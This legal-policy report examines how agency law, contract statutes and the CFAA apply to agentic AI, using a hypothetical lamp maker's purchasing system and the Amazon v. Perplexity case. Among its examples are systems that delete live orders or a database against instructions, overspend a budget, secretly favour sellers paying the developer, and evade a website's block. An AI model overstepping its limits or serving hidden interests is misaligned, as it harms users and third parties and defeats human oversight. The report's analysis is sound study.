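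Under the EU AI Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A manager who asks a purchasing system to screen job applicants is misusing it in this sense. If the manager instead asks it to tidy the order book, and it deletes 300 live orders that it has classed as duplicates, nobody has used it for the wrong purpose. The system has done an intended job badly by taking a step that no one chose. If it were a high-risk system, further requirements that bear on such a step would apply, including human oversight under Article 14, but it probably is not.

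### Regulators' working descriptions

Public bodies have written their own descriptions of these systems, but none is binding. The table relies on *Mind The Gap* for every description except that of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD's wording, from February 2026, appears in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Body | Description | Does the purchasing system fit if it works alone? |
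|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data | Software that pursues complex goals without step-by-step instruction, plans, uses tools and keeps a memory; "agentic AI" coordinates several agents | As an "AI agent", but not as "agentic AI" |
| Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator | Language models combined with other tools, able to plan, reason, act and learn | Yes |
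| NIST, the US standards institute | No separate description in its risk framework; AI systems in general have varying levels of autonomy | Only as an AI system |
| OECD | AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy; agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents working over extended periods | As an "AI agent", but generally not as "agentic AI" |
| Singapore, general framework of 2020 | No separate description; one category covers AI whose decisions people neither oversee nor can override | As AI, and in that category only if nobody could override it |

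Singapore also has a newer framework specifically for agentic AI, which the survey in *Mind The Gap* does not cover. The survey includes the OECD's older, general definition of AI but not its descriptions from February.

The bodies disagree most clearly about whether agentic AI requires several agents. This matters little to a seller, who receives the same order and deposit either way. But if a legislature attached duties to "agentic AI" as the OECD defines it, a company might avoid them by giving all the work to one system.

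### Four alleged errors

In *Mind The Gap*, Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego compared the definitions in eleven texts. Most of the texts come from governments or international bodies, but one is an academic working paper and another is a bank's press release. Only the EU AI Act is binding legislation. Osmond and Jego checked the definitions against what six AI developers have published about their own products and found four recurring errors.

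The first is anthropomorphism, or describing software in human terms. The European Commission's report on agentic AI, for instance, refers to "judgment calls". Osmond and Jego fear that such language distracts regulators from a system's permissions. The danger is real, but legislators can write that software "selects" a supplier without implying that it deliberates. Osmond and Jego's own definition uses similar words, and they cite with approval the statement in Google's documentation that these systems "set goals, plan, and execute tasks".

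They have a stronger case against definitions that require several agents, a mistake they call "architectural conflation." One system with write access to a database can do more harm than a group of models that only exchange messages.

Osmond and Jego are also largely right about what they call the myth of learning and memory. The New South Wales government describes agents that adapt "continuously through learning". In a standard product, the model stays fixed after deployment, and the software around it supplies stored text from earlier runs. Osmond and Jego worry that lawmakers will demand new certification for a system that "has not changed at all". That description goes too far, because the stored text is part of the system. If the purchasing system saves a note that one supplier delivers late, it may reject that supplier next month even though the model's parameters are the same.

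The remaining alleged error, the "levels of autonomy" fallacy, consists in treating autonomy as a matter of degree.

Osmond and Jego's proposed definition covers autonomous systems that pursue set goals by perceiving their context, planning and taking several steps. They act through tools, outside systems or other agents, and people intervene only minimally after setting the objectives. The definition is clearer than most of the texts in the survey, but it omits the execution loop, which the paper considers decisive. It also requires the system to adapt to human feedback while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails", so, read literally, it would no longer cover a system that broke through its guardrails.

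### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

*Mind The Gap* treats an execution loop as enough to make a system autonomous, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade autonomy by the user's role. A loop that waits for a manager's approval before sending an order may differ by only a few lines of code from one that does not. Those lines could be decisive in a dispute over the order, because the manager's approval would mean that a person had agreed to the purchase.

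The loop allows for degrees because a developer can limit how many times it repeats. With a limit of one, the system makes a single tool call and stops. With a limit of two, it can respond to one result, and with 500 it can run a whole procurement. No number in between separates one kind of system from another. The paper describes autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" before an action, which also allows for degrees, since the lamp maker could require confirmation for payments and waive it for emails. The paper calls some systems "highly agentic" and criticizes regulators for overlooking "Level 3" systems by concentrating on Levels 4 and 5.

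Even so, the structural claim is right on an important point. A chatbot without tools cannot order anything, however little it is supervised. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" also adds little to the EU definition, which attaches no consequence to any level. A law might need to refer both to the loop and tools that let software carry out a series of actions and to the user's role, which determines how much a person takes part in them.

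One drawback of the scale of user roles for legislators is that it describes the role the developer designed, which may not match what the user does. A manager who approves sixty requests in an afternoon without reading them counts as an approver on the scale but is in practice hardly even an observer. A law that relied on the scale would have to consider how people actually review the system's actions.

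### Do the prompt and tools fix the purpose?

The UK Information Commissioner's Office has warned that the purposes of an agentic system may be too broad. *Mind The Gap* replies that the purpose is "strictly bound by the system prompt" and by the tools the system can use.

Osmond and Jego's own paper gives good reason to doubt that a system prompt can strictly bind a system's purpose. They discuss a proposal by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi for AI systems that would check their planned actions against a treaty and refuse to break it. They object that such a check is "merely advanced prompt engineering" and not a structural constraint. That objection would also apply to a system prompt.

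The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis describes an incident that illustrates the problem. In 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an agentic coding tool made by Replit had deleted a live company database during a declared freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The tool's permissions evidently allowed the deletion even though its instructions prohibited it.

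Permissions are a firmer limit, but they limit actions, not purposes. If the lamp maker's system can read customer records to prepare invoices, it needs no new permission to search them for a customer who sells aluminium, although data protection law may forbid that second use. The regulator's worry about purposes is therefore reasonable, and so is Osmond and Jego's remedy of restricting access to the data.

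### What a definition needs to name

The legal difficulties in this report arise when software chooses its own steps towards a goal based on earlier results, can change things outside itself, and acts without timely human review. A court may have to deal with an act that no person chose, because the software selected the step itself. When the software changes things outside itself, for instance by paying a deposit or deleting an order, it affects sellers, customers and other third parties. Without timely review, people may have no real chance to stop the act before it takes effect.

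A definition that combined these features would cover the purchasing system when the manager only watches. It would exclude a program that sends the same form whenever stock falls below 500, because a programmer chose that step. It would also exclude a chatbot that only recommends suppliers, a system that waits for a person to examine every tool call, and the program that ranks job applicants, though the ranking program may need regulation for other reasons.

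Such a definition would not need to mention randomness, learning, human-like reasoning or the number of agents. The Californian committee's staff advised legislators to define these systems by their actions rather than their technical design. The staff's own sketch comes closest to these requirements, although it barely covers human review. *Mind The Gap* instead favours a law that covers prompts, permissions and orchestration code. Those details fit better in the duties that follow from a definition, where the requirements can vary with the risk. A company whose system can pay €25,000 without approval could then have to carry out stricter checks than one whose system can spend only €50.

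## Whether the law of agency fits software that acts for someone

When a company's human buyer places an order, the law of agency determines whether the company must honour it and who bears the loss if the buyer exceeded their authority. An agentic system that places orders raises the same questions. The rules about what a seller may rely on apply fairly well to software, but the rules that hold the buyer accountable do not, because they work only against someone who can agree to them, be sued and pay.

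### The elements of agency

Under section 1.01 of the *Restatement*, the principal must show assent to the agent acting on its behalf and under its control, and the agent must consent. The lamp maker shows assent when its manager gives the purchasing system a task. The system works on the company's behalf, and the company has the right to direct and stop it. But the system's consent is missing, because it takes on no obligation even if it replies "I'll get started".

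The *Restatement* also requires both the principal and the agent to be legal persons, and its comment on computer programs excludes software from both roles. Kolt points out that the comment cites only one article in support and omits earlier work that took the opposite view.

The scholars whom Kolt quotes disagree about whether the rule should change. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already accounts for agents who use discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions, so software that does the same raises nothing new. Anthony Bellia argued in 2001 that the resulting relationship would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent. Kolt draws one possible compromise from Samir Chopra and Laurence White, which is to apply agency law more readily as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman thinks this is backwards. A principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's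 actual or apparent authority, so agency law would release the user when software had strayed furthest.

### An €8,000 order from a human buyer

Suppose the lamp maker's manager tells a human buyer to spend up to €5,000 on cardboard boxes. A packaging firm offers a lower price per box on orders of at least €8,000, and the buyer accepts by email in the company's name.

Actual authority depends on what the principal has communicated and what the agent reasonably understands from it when acting. It includes implied authority, which fills the gaps in an instruction. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an assistant must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier although others charge $100 and $75. This is probably authorised, because the principal stressed urgency and set no price limit. The box buyer has much less discretion.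 Nobody could reasonably read "up to €5,000" as permission to spend €8,000, even on a bargain, so actual authority does not bind the lamp maker to this order.

Apparent authority may still bind the lamp maker. This rule protects a third party who reasonably believes that the buyer has authority, provided the belief comes from something the principal said or did. A job title, a company email address and a history of paid orders all count, but the buyer's own assurances do not. If the lamp maker has already paid for three orders of about €8,000 placed by the same buyer, it is very probably bound to this one despite its private limit, unless the manager had told the packaging firm about that limit.

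The lamp maker can also ratify the order, which means approving it afterwards with the same effect as if the buyer had been authorized from the start. It can ratify by conduct, for example by using the boxes after learning how the buyer obtained them. It must know the material facts and accept the whole bargain, so it cannot keep all the boxes and pay only €5,000.

If none of these rules binds the company, the packaging firm can bring a claim against the buyer. Someone who claims to contract for another person implicitly promises that they have the power to do so, and is liable if they do not.

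The buyer also owes duties to the lamp maker, including the duty of obedience, which requires a legal agent to stay within actual authority and follow lawful instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) discusses an agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If that exceeds the agent's authority, the agent owes the principal the $50 difference. On the same reasoning, the buyer would owe the lamp maker €3,000 if the company had to pay for the order, though a court might deduct the value of the extra boxes.

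The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit. It forbids profiting personally from the principal's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the principal, or using the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes. A buyer who chose the packaging firm in return for a free holiday would breach this duty even if the order came to only €4,900.

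### The same order from a purchasing system

Now suppose the agentic system receives the manager's instruction and accepts the firm's offer, and a court is willing to apply these rules by analogy.

The test for actual authority refers to what the agent reasonably believed. A court could avoid the question of whether software has beliefs by asking how a reasonable buyer would have understood the instruction. With a limit of €5,000, the answer is the same as before. This approach is harder to apply when the user sets no limit, though a court can still use it. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping system that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees. They suggest that an instruction to buy groceries might imply getting them at the best price, but that this gives less guidance just after an outbreak of bird flu, when the system must weigh a high price against going without a staple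 food.

Apparent authority is the easiest doctrine to apply to software, because it depends on the company's conduct and the seller's belief. If the lamp maker gave the system a purchasing address and paid for its earlier orders, the packaging firm has the same reason to trust the next one. Ratification also applies, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) says a court might look for it when an automated purchase exceeds a customer's instructions. But automation makes it harder to prove the knowledge that ratification requires. If accounting software pays the €8,000 invoice before anyone has seen the order, the payment is weak evidence that the company approved.

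The remaining rules are much less useful here. The system never consented to obey or be loyal, so the lamp maker has no claim against it for the excess €3,000. The packaging firm cannot sue it for falsely claiming authority. Even if a statute allowed such a suit, the system would have no money to pay damages. If apparent authority exists, then, the lamp maker bears the loss unless it has a claim against the developer.

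Without apparent authority, the seller may bear the loss. Suppose the system opens a new webmail account and writes to a firm that has never dealt with the lamp maker. The firm's belief that the system has authority rests entirely on what the system wrote, so it cannot be traced to the lamp maker. A human buyer would be personally liable, but there is none here. A similar problem arises when the seller does not know that a principal exists. Desai and Riedl explain that a human agent who conceals the principal becomes a party to the contract, so the seller can enforce it against the agent. Software cannot become a party in this way. These cases support Chesterman's objection, since strict use of agency law would leave an innocent seller worse off because the buyer was a machine.

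Stanford Law School suggests filling the gap by treating the company that provides the purchasing service as the customer's legal agent, since a company can consent, be sued and pay. If the software overspent, the customer could claim against that company. But the company would first have to agree to act on the customer's behalf, and Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for agentic systems to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms commonly do. A label in those terms would not settle whether the company is an agent, because courts look at the substance of the relationship. The idea also would not help a lamp maker that built its own system, because it would be claiming against itself.

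### Contracts through "electronic agents"

American legislators dealt with contracts made by software long before agentic systems existed, and without using agency law. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, and Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in 2000. Both define an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent, and the official comments to UETA describe it as a tool of the person who uses it.

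Under UETA, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms, and one program can form a contract with a person. E-SIGN prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". On this approach, the packaging firm needs to show only that the lamp maker used the system to send its acceptance. The €5,000 limit is then an internal matter, like a shop's unpublished rule about discounts. The tribunal in the Air Canada case reasoned similarly when it treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

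The statutes leave more open when the system chooses the terms while it is running. Suppose the packaging firm offers its low price only if the lamp maker buys all its boxes there for two years, and the system agrees. The owner of an ordinary web shop has at least written the terms on which the software sells, but nobody at the lamp maker wrote this clause or thought about exclusivity. UETA removes the objection that no one read the clause, but does not settle whether the lamp maker, by deciding to use the system, agreed to whatever the system accepts. UETA treats an electronic record as a person's if it "was the act of the person", and E-SIGN's condition about attribution is no more specific. The official comments to UETA assume software that stays within its preset programming, but acknowledge that programs might come to act autonomously and leave courts to interpret the definition of "electronic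 agent" accordingly.

UETA also lets an individual avoid the effect of some errors made while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. It has no matching rule for a company whose own system makes the error. The lamp maker would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which helps most readily when the other party knew or had reason to know of the mistake.

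The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed both problems in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions, and otherwise attributes them to whoever uses the system to take them. However, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

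An €8,000 order for boxes at a normal price would bind the lamp maker under this rule, unless the system had told the packaging firm about the €5,000 budget. Apparent authority would give much the same result, because both rules depend on what the seller had reason to think. But agency law requires the seller to find a source of authority, while the model law presumes that the user is bound unless an exception applies. The presumption better protects a seller who gets an email from an unfamiliar system. The exception may help deployers less than it appears to, because a company that knows its system negotiates unpredictably will struggle to show that it could not have expected an odd clause.

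### Kolt's account of the principal's problem

These contract rules apply after the order has gone out. Kolt is more concerned with how someone who delegates a task can get it done properly in the first place. *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law and the economic theory of delegation to identify what can go wrong, without arguing that agentic systems are legal agents. Its main example is a user who gives a system $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

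One difficulty is that the system may have information the user lacks. Before using a general assistant to manage an online business, the user may not know whether it can do the job. Afterwards, the user may see a profit but be unable to tell whether the system made it honestly. A human agent must disclose facts the principal would want to know. Kolt doubts that this duty can simply be extended to AI systems, because researchers still cannot reliably establish what a language model "knows" or whether its reports are accurate.

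The scope of authority is also uncertain, because the instruction doesn't specify a platform, products or customers. A human agent has to interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes has to ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train systems to be uncertain about what their principals want, which would make them more likely to ask. Each question takes up some of the time that delegation was meant to save the user, but one question about the minimum order would have avoided the €8,000 problem.

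A duty of loyalty is valuable because it covers situations that the user did not think to mention. Kolt describes the evidence that current systems pursue their own interests as limited but growing. Even a system with no such interests could act against its user, for example by using confidential information to train models that the user never asked for. Kolt finds this unsurprising, because the most advanced systems come from companies that have to make a profit. Kolt admits that translating a duty of loyalty into software is, on some level, the whole problem of getting AI to do what people want.

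Principals usually manage human agents with rewards, supervision and penalties. Kolt argues that each may fail with software:

- Rewards such as commissions and profit shares work on people who want money. Software does not want money unless someone builds it to, and Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that doing so would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence, which a bonus cannot cure.
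- Supervision is difficult when a system acts very fast, on a large scale or in unexpected ways. If people must check everything, they lose much of the benefit of delegating. Other AI systems can do the checking, but they may have the same weaknesses. Even good monitoring only reveals a problem and leaves someone else to stop it.
- Penalties need a target with something to lose. A fine, a prison sentence or a damaged reputation means nothing to software. Users can shut a system down, but in some settings that would be very costly.

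This argument is persuasive about penalties aimed at the software itself, but less so about penalties for developers and deployers, who care about money and reputation and can change how a system behaves. Kolt's own proposals include liability for those companies and better ways to observe what agentic systems do.

### What technical limits can do

Desai and Riedl share Kolt's doubts about rewards and penalties, but they think some software engineering controls are arguably stronger than legal controls on human agents.

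Their main example is the application programming interface, or API, a defined set of requests that one program will accept from another. A shop's API might let outside software search the catalogue, reserve an item and pay, and reject everything else. A user can tell an agentic system to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than $4 each, but the purchase goes through only if the shop's systems accept the order. A human agent can ignore a rule and risk the penalty, but a program cannot make another program carry out a request it does not accept, at least while the interface works as designed.

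Desai and Riedl make a similar comparison about information. The law can order a human agent to keep the principal informed, but the agent has ample room to disobey, whereas engineers can build reporting into software and leave it little room to do otherwise. They can also have the software give a seller reliable information about who the principal is and how far its authority extends. A seller dealing with a human agent mostly depends on the agent's honesty and fear of liability.

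The lamp maker could use both ideas. It could route every order through a program that rejects any total above €5,000, so the system's acceptance would never reach the packaging firm. It could also attach a machine-readable statement of the limit to every message. The firm could then hardly claim it believed the system had authority to spend €8,000, so this technical measure would also change the legal result.

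But the controls have to be in the right place. If the lamp maker only caps payments from its bank account, the system can still accept the offer by email, and the company may then owe €8,000 that its own bank settings prevent it from paying. The packaging firm's interface doesn't protect the lamp maker either, because it is there to protect the firm, which has no reason to turn away a customer that can pay. Some systems also type, click and scroll through websites much as a person does, as Kolt says of OpenAI's Operator, so a seller may not know to ask about the software's authority.

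A fixed limit also works only for what someone has anticipated and can state precisely. A program can compare €8,000 with €5,000, but a rule that recognises an unwise exclusivity clause is much harder to write. For choices like that, Desai and Riedl rely on training models to follow human values, and they would add the agent's duty of loyalty to those values. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that they also want systems to explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes. Both measures are sensible, but training makes bad choices less likely without ruling them out, and an explanation helps only if someone reads it. The claim that technology can restrain software more firmly than law restrains people is therefore convincing for spending caps and access rights, but much less so for the discretion that worries Kolt.

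The two articles also differ on whom an agentic system should serve. Kolt thinks loyalty to the user alone is too narrow, because a system running a shop might discriminate unfairly on price or buy products that do great environmental harm. Desai and Riedl object that engineers can do little with an instruction to serve many competing interests unless someone ranks those interests. The lamp maker's manager might want the cheapest boxes while others would prefer recycled ones, and "loyalty" does not determine which the system should buy.

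### Shadow principals

Besides its user and the wider public, a system might be loyal to its developers. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, describes developers as "shadow principals" who have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what the system does, even while it is supposed to be acting for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the phrase more broadly to include platform providers and advertisers.

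The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping system that its developer has configured to favour retailers that share revenue. The developer can do this through standing instructions and connections to particular shops, neither of which the user sees. Riedl and Desai describe a similar case in which a user wants an item for less than $500. The system finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the system has a deal with that seller.

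None of the rules about authority helps the user. The purchase is within the limit, so the user is bound and the seller keeps the money. The system has also followed its instructions exactly. The user has lost $25 and will probably never know, because the cheaper offer did not appear. If a human buyer had done this for a secret commission, it would be a clear breach of the duty of loyalty, and the user could usually claim the commission as well as the loss. The software owes no such duty, and the developer can argue that it never agreed to act for the user.

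Technical limits are also a weaker remedy here than for the €8,000 order, where the lamp maker could set its own spending cap and would notice an excessive invoice. The favoured retailer's invoice looks normal, and the developer controls the settings that produced it. Desai and Riedl want developers to build loyalty into their systems, but a developer that earns money from referrals has a reason not to.

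"Principal" is an odd word for such a developer. An ordinary principal is bound by the contracts its agent makes, whereas the developer influences the purchase without paying for it. Lee makes a similar point. In The Regulatory Review's summary, shadow principals fall outside the existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. Lee would keep the tools of agency law, including the duty of loyalty, but adapt them.

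Stanford Law School's suggestion to treat the provider as the user's agent would cover the same conduct, because a legal agent may not take secret commissions. That seems simpler when one company builds the shopping system and offers it directly to the public. It works less well, and Lee's approach may be more useful, when the influence comes from a developer that supplies the model for another company's product and has no dealings with the user.

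Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer systems, particularly in fields such as finance and healthcare. It reports that no current rules require either to disclose conflicts of interest. That claim is too broad if it includes the European Union, where consumer law already prohibits search services from hiding that a seller paid for a higher ranking. But that rule assumes a person is looking at the list of results. Christoph Busch, whose work is summarised in The Regulatory Review, warns that EU disclosure rules in general depend on people evaluating product information, which they no longer do when software makes the purchase. A shopping system could receive a notice about paid rankings and buy the item without showing the notice to anyone. A duty of loyalty would apply to the developer even if the user never saw the notice.

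## Whose act it is when the software acts

Before a court can hold anyone responsible for what an agentic system did, it has to treat the event as the act of a particular person, a step lawyers call attribution. Agency law offers one way to do this, but many statutes forbid a person to do something without mentioning agency, and the court has to work out who did it. In 2026 a US appeals court considered a shopping assistant made by the AI company Perplexity and decided that the customer who asked for the goods was the one who had entered Amazon's computers.

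### How the assistant shopped on Amazon

Perplexity released its web browser, Comet, in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agentic system called the Assistant. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of a user who asks for the best price on a 24-pack of toilet paper and then tells the browser to order it.

The Assistant runs partly in the user's browser and partly on Perplexity's servers. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant then sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and return instructions for navigating the site. The browser carries out these instructions, so every request that reaches Amazon comes from the user's computer. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) explained this arrangement to the appeals court in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible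 Data Collection*, and the court found their account the clearest it had. Perplexity also said that users' login details stay on their own devices (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Amazon had trouble enforcing the ban because Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string, a short label that browsers send to websites to identify the software making the request. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon found another way to recognise and block Comet, and Perplexity released an update that evaded the block. Whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label is still in dispute.

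In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" identification and of putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that Comet gave shoppers worse service, for example because they couldn't add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon sued in November.

### The March injunction

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. A company can sue under it when someone intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Protected computers include those used in interstate commerce, such as Amazon's servers. Amazon also sued under a similar California statute.

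On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, against Perplexity, after indicating at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, "through its Comet browser", entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's loss was well over $5,000, counting the hours its staff spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

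A customer's permission may not be enough to let software act on the customer's own account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered a company whose website gathered people's contacts from several social networks onto one page. During a promotion, Power Ventures caused messages to go out to its users' friends within Facebook. The users had agreed to this, but the court held Power liable for continuing after it received a cease-and-desist letter from Facebook. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and visits the bank carrying a shotgun. Once the bank has thrown that person out, the friend's consent doesn't entitle them to return.

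If Perplexity was in Power's position, Amazon's warnings settled whether its access was authorized. But *Power Ventures* concerned whether the visitor had permission, and nobody in that case seriously asked who the visitor was. Chesney's order likewise assumed that Perplexity was the visitor. EFF called the court's reliance on *Power Ventures* its fundamental mistake.

The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold before it could take effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March, the day the ban was due to start.

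### The Ninth Circuit's decision

Three judges heard the appeal in June. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said much of the case depended on the proper analogy. One possibility, he said, was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. On that analogy, Amazon would probably have won.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at the checkout without Apple being considered a visitor to the shop. It argued that the Assistant was "mere computer software" and that any intention belonged to the user. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously and, in Perplexity's own words, "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon said the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct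 it.

The panel ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person, including a company. The Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one who gains access. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but the judges held that these activities "by themselves" did not amount to entry, and that the user had entered with the Assistant's help.

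Smith found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied in this civil suit because the CFAA's words mean the same in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity was accessing Amazon illegally, its customers might be helping it commit a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted to expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

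Neither of the main precedents fitted well. The court in *Power Ventures* had assumed, without discussion, that Power gained access. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a district court had found no access by a company whose browser extension passively recorded the data that Facebook sent to users, but the Assistant does more than record. Smith treated the Californian claim as depending on the outcome of the federal one.

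The panel also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but shoppers had chosen to use it and might not blame Amazon for the results. The examples of security risks from Amazon's expert included only one shopping website, which was not Amazon's.

Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The panel did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, or whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to gain entry itself. The decision also concerned only a preliminary injunction. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out, the judges assessed Amazon's chances on the evidence so far and gave no final judgment.

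### What decided the case

The statement that the Assistant is a tool did not decide the case by itself, although it has attracted the most attention. "Whoever" excludes software but includes companies, so the act could have been either the user's or that of Perplexity, the company Amazon had sued. Both contributed to what the tool did, since the user asked for the goods and Perplexity's servers computed how to get to them. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, describes the primary issue as whether the tool was a person, which overstates the definition's importance. The panel attributed the act to the user because only the user's browser contacted Amazon and because the user had directed the task.

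The reasoning is thinnest on the California statute, which also applies to a person who causes a computer to be accessed, and which defines access to include causing input to a computer's processing. A company whose servers decide where the browser goes next looks like a cause of that input. Smith answered that the inquiry still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and concluded that this was the user. But two people can cause the same event, and the opinion does not explain why Perplexity was not also a cause.

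The ruling has a practical merit that does not depend on this reasoning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* calls it a win for user control and for the journalists and researchers who study online platforms, who also use software that automates a person's access to their own information. Under Amazon's theory, a platform that disliked such research could have sent the toolmaker a letter and then sued it under a hacking law.

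### After the ruling

On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider. According to MLex's (2026) summary of the petition, Amazon argued that the panel had refused to follow *Power Ventures* and had not deferred to the trial judge's findings of fact. It also warned that website owners would lose the ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

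Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The accusation could matter a great deal because the panel limited its decision to the record before it. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers do more than the judges believed, it could also ask for a new ruling on access.

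The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords, because anything a user shares goes into secure storage. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping assistants to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

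Contract law may well serve Amazon better. Smith noted that the ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to the case of hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an important ruling on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

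A contract claim still raises the question of who did what, because it requires someone who made a promise, and Amazon's customers are the ones who promised not to use such software. Amazon would presumably rather not sue them. To succeed against Perplexity, it has to show that the company itself accepted the terms or is liable for its part in customers' breach of them.

### If the assistant ran in the cloud

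Suppose Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and the user only typed requests into a phone. Amazon would receive the same clicks for the same toilet paper, but they would come from Perplexity's computers, so Perplexity could no longer argue that none of its machines had ever contacted Amazon. The company would probably also need a way to log in as the customer, which would bring the case closer to Judge Tung's analogy of the key. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn developers that such a design could lead to a different result.

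The route of the traffic is a sensible test for a statute about entering computers, but a poor guide to responsibility in general. A developer could move the browser from the user's laptop to a data centre without changing what the software decides or what the user knows, yet the person who "accessed" Amazon might change. If the route decides liability, a developer that wants to avoid the CFAA will keep the browser on the user's machine and still choose the clicks from its own computers.

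The route might not be decisive even in the cloud. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's article, compares the case to a dispute over Cablevision, which let customers record television programmes on its equipment. The copies were stored on Cablevision's machines, but a federal appeals court held in 2008 that the customers had made them, because the customers pressed the button. By analogy, the user of a cloud assistant might still be the one who visits Amazon.

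The Cablevision court distinguished between asking an employee, who then decides to operate the copier, and commanding a machine that automatically obeys. That reasoning fits agentic systems less well. Someone who records a particular programme has decided what the machine will copy, whereas someone who asks an agentic system for a good price on toilet paper leaves the choice of product and seller open, which is more like asking the employee.

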